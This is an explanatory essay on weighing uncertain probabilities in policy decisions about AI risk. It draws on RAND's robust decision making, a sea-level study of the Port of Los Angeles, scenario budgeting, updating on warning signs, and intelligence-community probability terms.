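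In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. If these were ten-year risks, optimal spending under Jones's formula would be about 5% and 27% of GDP. Both groups could therefore support a huge increase in spending while disagreeing fivefold about its size. But the effectiveness of the spending is at least as uncertain as the risk, since nobody knows how much the risk would fall if we spent a year's GDP on it. When Jones assumes that the risk is low and spending is ineffective, he finds that it is best to spend nothing.

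### Deciding with a range

The forecaster may be unwilling to choose a single number between 4% and 8%. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses several rules philosophers have proposed for such cases. The table applies them to the reserve that costs $1 billion and would save $15 billion.

| Rule | What it allows | Build the reserve? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either choice is acceptable |
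| Maximal | Any option that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range | Either choice is acceptable |
| MaxMinEU | The option with the best worst-case expected result | Yes, because $1 billion is less than the $1.2 billion expected loss at 8% |
| HurwiczEU | The option with the best weighted average of its worst and best expected results | Yes, if the worst result gets more than two thirds of the weight |

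The Liberal and Maximal rules permit both choices, so they don't help her decide. HurwiczEU gives an answer, but in this example it amounts to choosing a single probability. Someone who gives the worst result three quarters of the weight will make the same choice as someone who believes the risk is 7%.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that all these rules give too much influence to one or two extreme probabilities. If 99 advisers put the risk at 4% and one puts it at 8%, MaxMinEU uses the 8%. It seems more sensible to choose the option that does well for most of the plausible probabilities, but then somebody has to decide how to count them.

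### Hardening the Port of Los Angeles

Robust decision making, a method that RAND developed around 2000, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. They ask only afterward whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a container terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. When the port next upgraded the terminal, it could spend an extra 1% of the upgrade's cost on flood protection. Without that protection, rising seas might force the port to rebuild early.

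The researchers tested 500 combinations of five uncertain factors: the speed and starting date of an abrupt rise in sea level, changes in the short-term peaks caused by storms and tides, the terminal's lifetime, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. Protecting the terminal cost more than it saved in 327 cases and paid off in 173. In a few cases it saved up to 20 times its cost.

An algorithm then searched for a simple description of the cases in which protection paid. It found three conditions: the sea rises early and fast, by about two metres in total by 2100; the terminal lasts more than 50 years; and the short-term peaks become considerably higher. Protection paid in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions. The port's tolerance for flooding made little difference.

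Sriver and colleagues calculated that protection would be worth buying if this scenario had at least a 7% chance. Two sets of sea-level projections gave the first condition probabilities of 14% and 16%. The probability that the other two conditions both hold would need to be at least 44%, for example about 67% each if they are independent. None of the port's terminals had lasted 50 years, and the required change in the peaks was at the high end of the evidence. The researchers concluded that the port could reasonably decline to protect this terminal.

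The method doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of every future. The port only had to judge whether one combination of conditions was more or less likely than 7%. The method also partly solves the problem of vague labels, because the decision determines where the scenario begins and ends. An employment ministry could look for the speed of automation at which its unemployment insurance would run out of money, without deciding whether that speed counts as "rapid".

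### Probabilities through the back door

Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robust decision making, which appeals to people who distrust probabilities, implicitly relies on them. A plan is robust if it works in a wide range of futures, and judging how wide the range is requires weighting the futures in some way. An analyst who counts every future equally has in effect given each one the same probability.

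Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply that analysts could give when they test a plan against a range of probabilities. On some views of uncertainty, no probability in the range is the correct one, so analysts can weight the probabilities without saying how likely each is to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this reply fails when analysts count futures, as in Los Angeles, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

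The port study did use equal weights. To get the 7% threshold, Sriver and colleagues averaged the savings separately for cases inside and outside the scenario, treating the cases in each group as equally likely. They acknowledge that the threshold would be higher, and the argument against protection stronger, if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others.

The range of each factor also matters. The study considered lifetimes from 30 to 100 years, and 71% of that range is longer than 50 years if lifetimes are spread evenly. If the longest lifetime had been 70 years, the share would have been 50%. The 173 successes in 500 cases therefore don't mean that protection had a 35% chance of paying off, and Sriver and colleagues warn against reading the sample that way.

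Studies of other decisions suggest that the choice of distributions and scenarios affects some results more than others. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, tested a reservoir system in Ethiopia under four different assumptions about how future conditions were distributed. Wider distributions made the plans look less robust, and the choice of distribution could change which weaknesses the analysis found. In another test case, *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) found that the choice of scenarios strongly affected each option's score but had relatively little effect on how the options ranked. These choices may therefore matter less to an analyst who only needs to know which plan is best than to one who needs to know how robust that plan is.

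The method is still useful, even though the objection is correct. Sriver and colleagues also ran an ordinary analysis with a probability for nearly every factor and reached the same recommendation. The robust version made it easier to see which beliefs that recommendation depended on.

### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of AGI as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They compare AI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like those of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on their probability, because the events are plausible and would do great damage.

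Their main reason is that the forecasts are too unreliable for anything more exact. They consider the growth in computing power and investment strong evidence about the direction of AI, but consider predictions of specific dates weak. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chipmakers worked to meet, and forecasts of fast AI progress may likewise attract the money and talent that speed it up. Finally, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

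Sarma and colleagues favour measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They would time other measures according to the evidence. Security rules should take effect when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if it has not been released. Help for displaced workers can begin once jobs are lost, although governments need to set up the programmes years earlier.

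This advice works well for choosing which futures to plan for, since an agency can afford to write several contingency plans. It is less helpful for dividing a budget. Suppose an agency has $100 million for three programmes, each useful in only one of the scenarios. If the three scenarios matter equally and the benefit of each programme grows with the logarithm of its funding, the best split matches the probabilities. With probabilities of 25% for slow, 50% for moderate and 25% for rapid progress, that means $25 million, $50 million and $25 million. If success matters four times as much under rapid progress as in the other scenarios, the best split is about $14 million, $29 million and $57 million.

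An agency that refuses to use probabilities still has to divide the money among its three programmes. If it gives each programme a third, it is acting as if the scenarios were equally likely and equally important. Officials may have good reasons for an equal split, such as satisfying three departments, but they can't avoid weighting the scenarios.

Sarma and colleagues also rely on weights in places. They say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too early. This argument applies the threshold rule without numbers, and it works only if the shorter timeline is likely enough. They recognise that it can be taken too far, since a large enough catastrophe makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile, and money spent on precautions is no longer available for present problems.

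Budgets can be hard to agree on even when people use probabilities. According to *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, experts have disagreed so much about how research spending would affect energy technologies that their estimates led to conflicting funding recommendations. An agency in that position can calculate the best budget under each expert's probabilities, fund what every budget includes, and debate the rest.

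### How signs should move the weights

The agency's weights should change as evidence arrives. Suppose it watches for AI doing more than half of the research at leading AI companies by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automation on this scale should make planners revise their slower scenarios. The agency thinks this has a 20% chance of happening if the world is heading for slow progress, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid.

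If the sign appears, the agency multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of seeing the sign in that scenario. Only the ratios between these chances matter, so it can multiply by 1, 2 and 4. Weights of 25, 50 and 25 become 25, 100 and 100. Dividing by their total, 225, gives about 11%, 44% and 44%.

The last column of the table shows the overall risk of catastrophe if the risk is 2% under slow progress, 5% under moderate and 10% under rapid.

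| Evidence | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5.5% |
| The sign appears | 11% | 44% | 44% | 6.9% |
| The sign doesn't appear | 36% | 55% | 9% | 4.4% |
| The sign and another, equally strong and independent | 4% | 32% | 64% | 8.1% |

For the reserve with a 6.7% threshold, the sign would change the decision from no to yes, but the expected gain would be only about $33 million on a cost of $1 billion. A second independent sign would raise the gain to about $210 million. None of this evidence would change the decision for the reserve with a 2% threshold.

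Not seeing a sign is informative only if the sign had a good chance of appearing. If its chances had been 2%, 4% and 8%, seeing it would have had the same effect, but not seeing it would have barely changed the weights.

Sarma and colleagues warn against making such signs automatic triggers for policy. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that start a reassessment, and think annual reviews would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which describes a method from RAND and Metaculus, similarly recommends updating the scenarios with new forecasts and re-examining them when the answer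 to a forecasting question contradicts a key assumption.

Even without an automatic trigger, officials should write down how likely they think each sign is in each scenario before they know whether it will appear. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that an unwelcome sign was to be expected anyway.

### What "very unlikely" means

Officials often receive probabilities as words. US intelligence agencies use a scale of seven terms from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each term has a permitted alternative, such as "remote" for "almost no chance".

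| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A shared scale is useful because people interpret ordinary words differently. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or many verb forms. "AI could transform the economy by 2030" might therefore mean a 5% chance to its author and a 50% chance to a minister. Dhami (2018) warns that such misunderstandings can accumulate when one agency bases its report on another's.

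Even with agreed definitions, the words are often too coarse for a decision. A risk of 4% to 8% falls partly under "almost no chance" and partly under "very unlikely". "Very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20%, so an official with a threshold of 6.7% can't tell from it whether to act. The scale also stops at 1%, above the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, so it has no term to distinguish that estimate from one in 15 million.

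A veteran writer and editor of intelligence assessments argues in The Cipher Brief that the scale is already too fine, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The writer also reports that very few assessments use the framework. The complaint about false precision is fair, but wider categories would make it even harder to compare a risk with a threshold. Intelligence agencies have also experimented with numbers. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its major product lines as early as 1976.

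Analysts also state their confidence in a judgment, which can show readers how much evidence a probability is based on. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), agencies have struggled to use confidence levels because the directive never defined them.

### What to publish with the number

A published scenario probability should come with the exact question, who answered it, the options they saw, how widely their answers varied, and the rule for deciding which option came true. Each of these can change what the number means or how much readers should trust it. The intelligence directive *ICD 203* usefully requires analysts to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change how uncertain they are.

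The economists' 14% for rapid AI progress shows how much of this can fit in a short paragraph:

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast how an imaginary panel of experts would rate AI progress up to the end of 2030. On average, they gave a 14% probability that the panel's most common choice would be "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate". There is no rule for choosing the panel's members. Respondents read a description of each scenario and saw averages from an earlier survey. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished the survey.

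The paragraph still needs the range that contains the middle half of the economists' answers. An average of 14% could come from 69 people who all said about 14%, or from 60 who said 5% and nine who said 74%. A government with a 20% threshold might reasonably ignore the scenario in the first case, but in the second it would want to hear from the nine before deciding.
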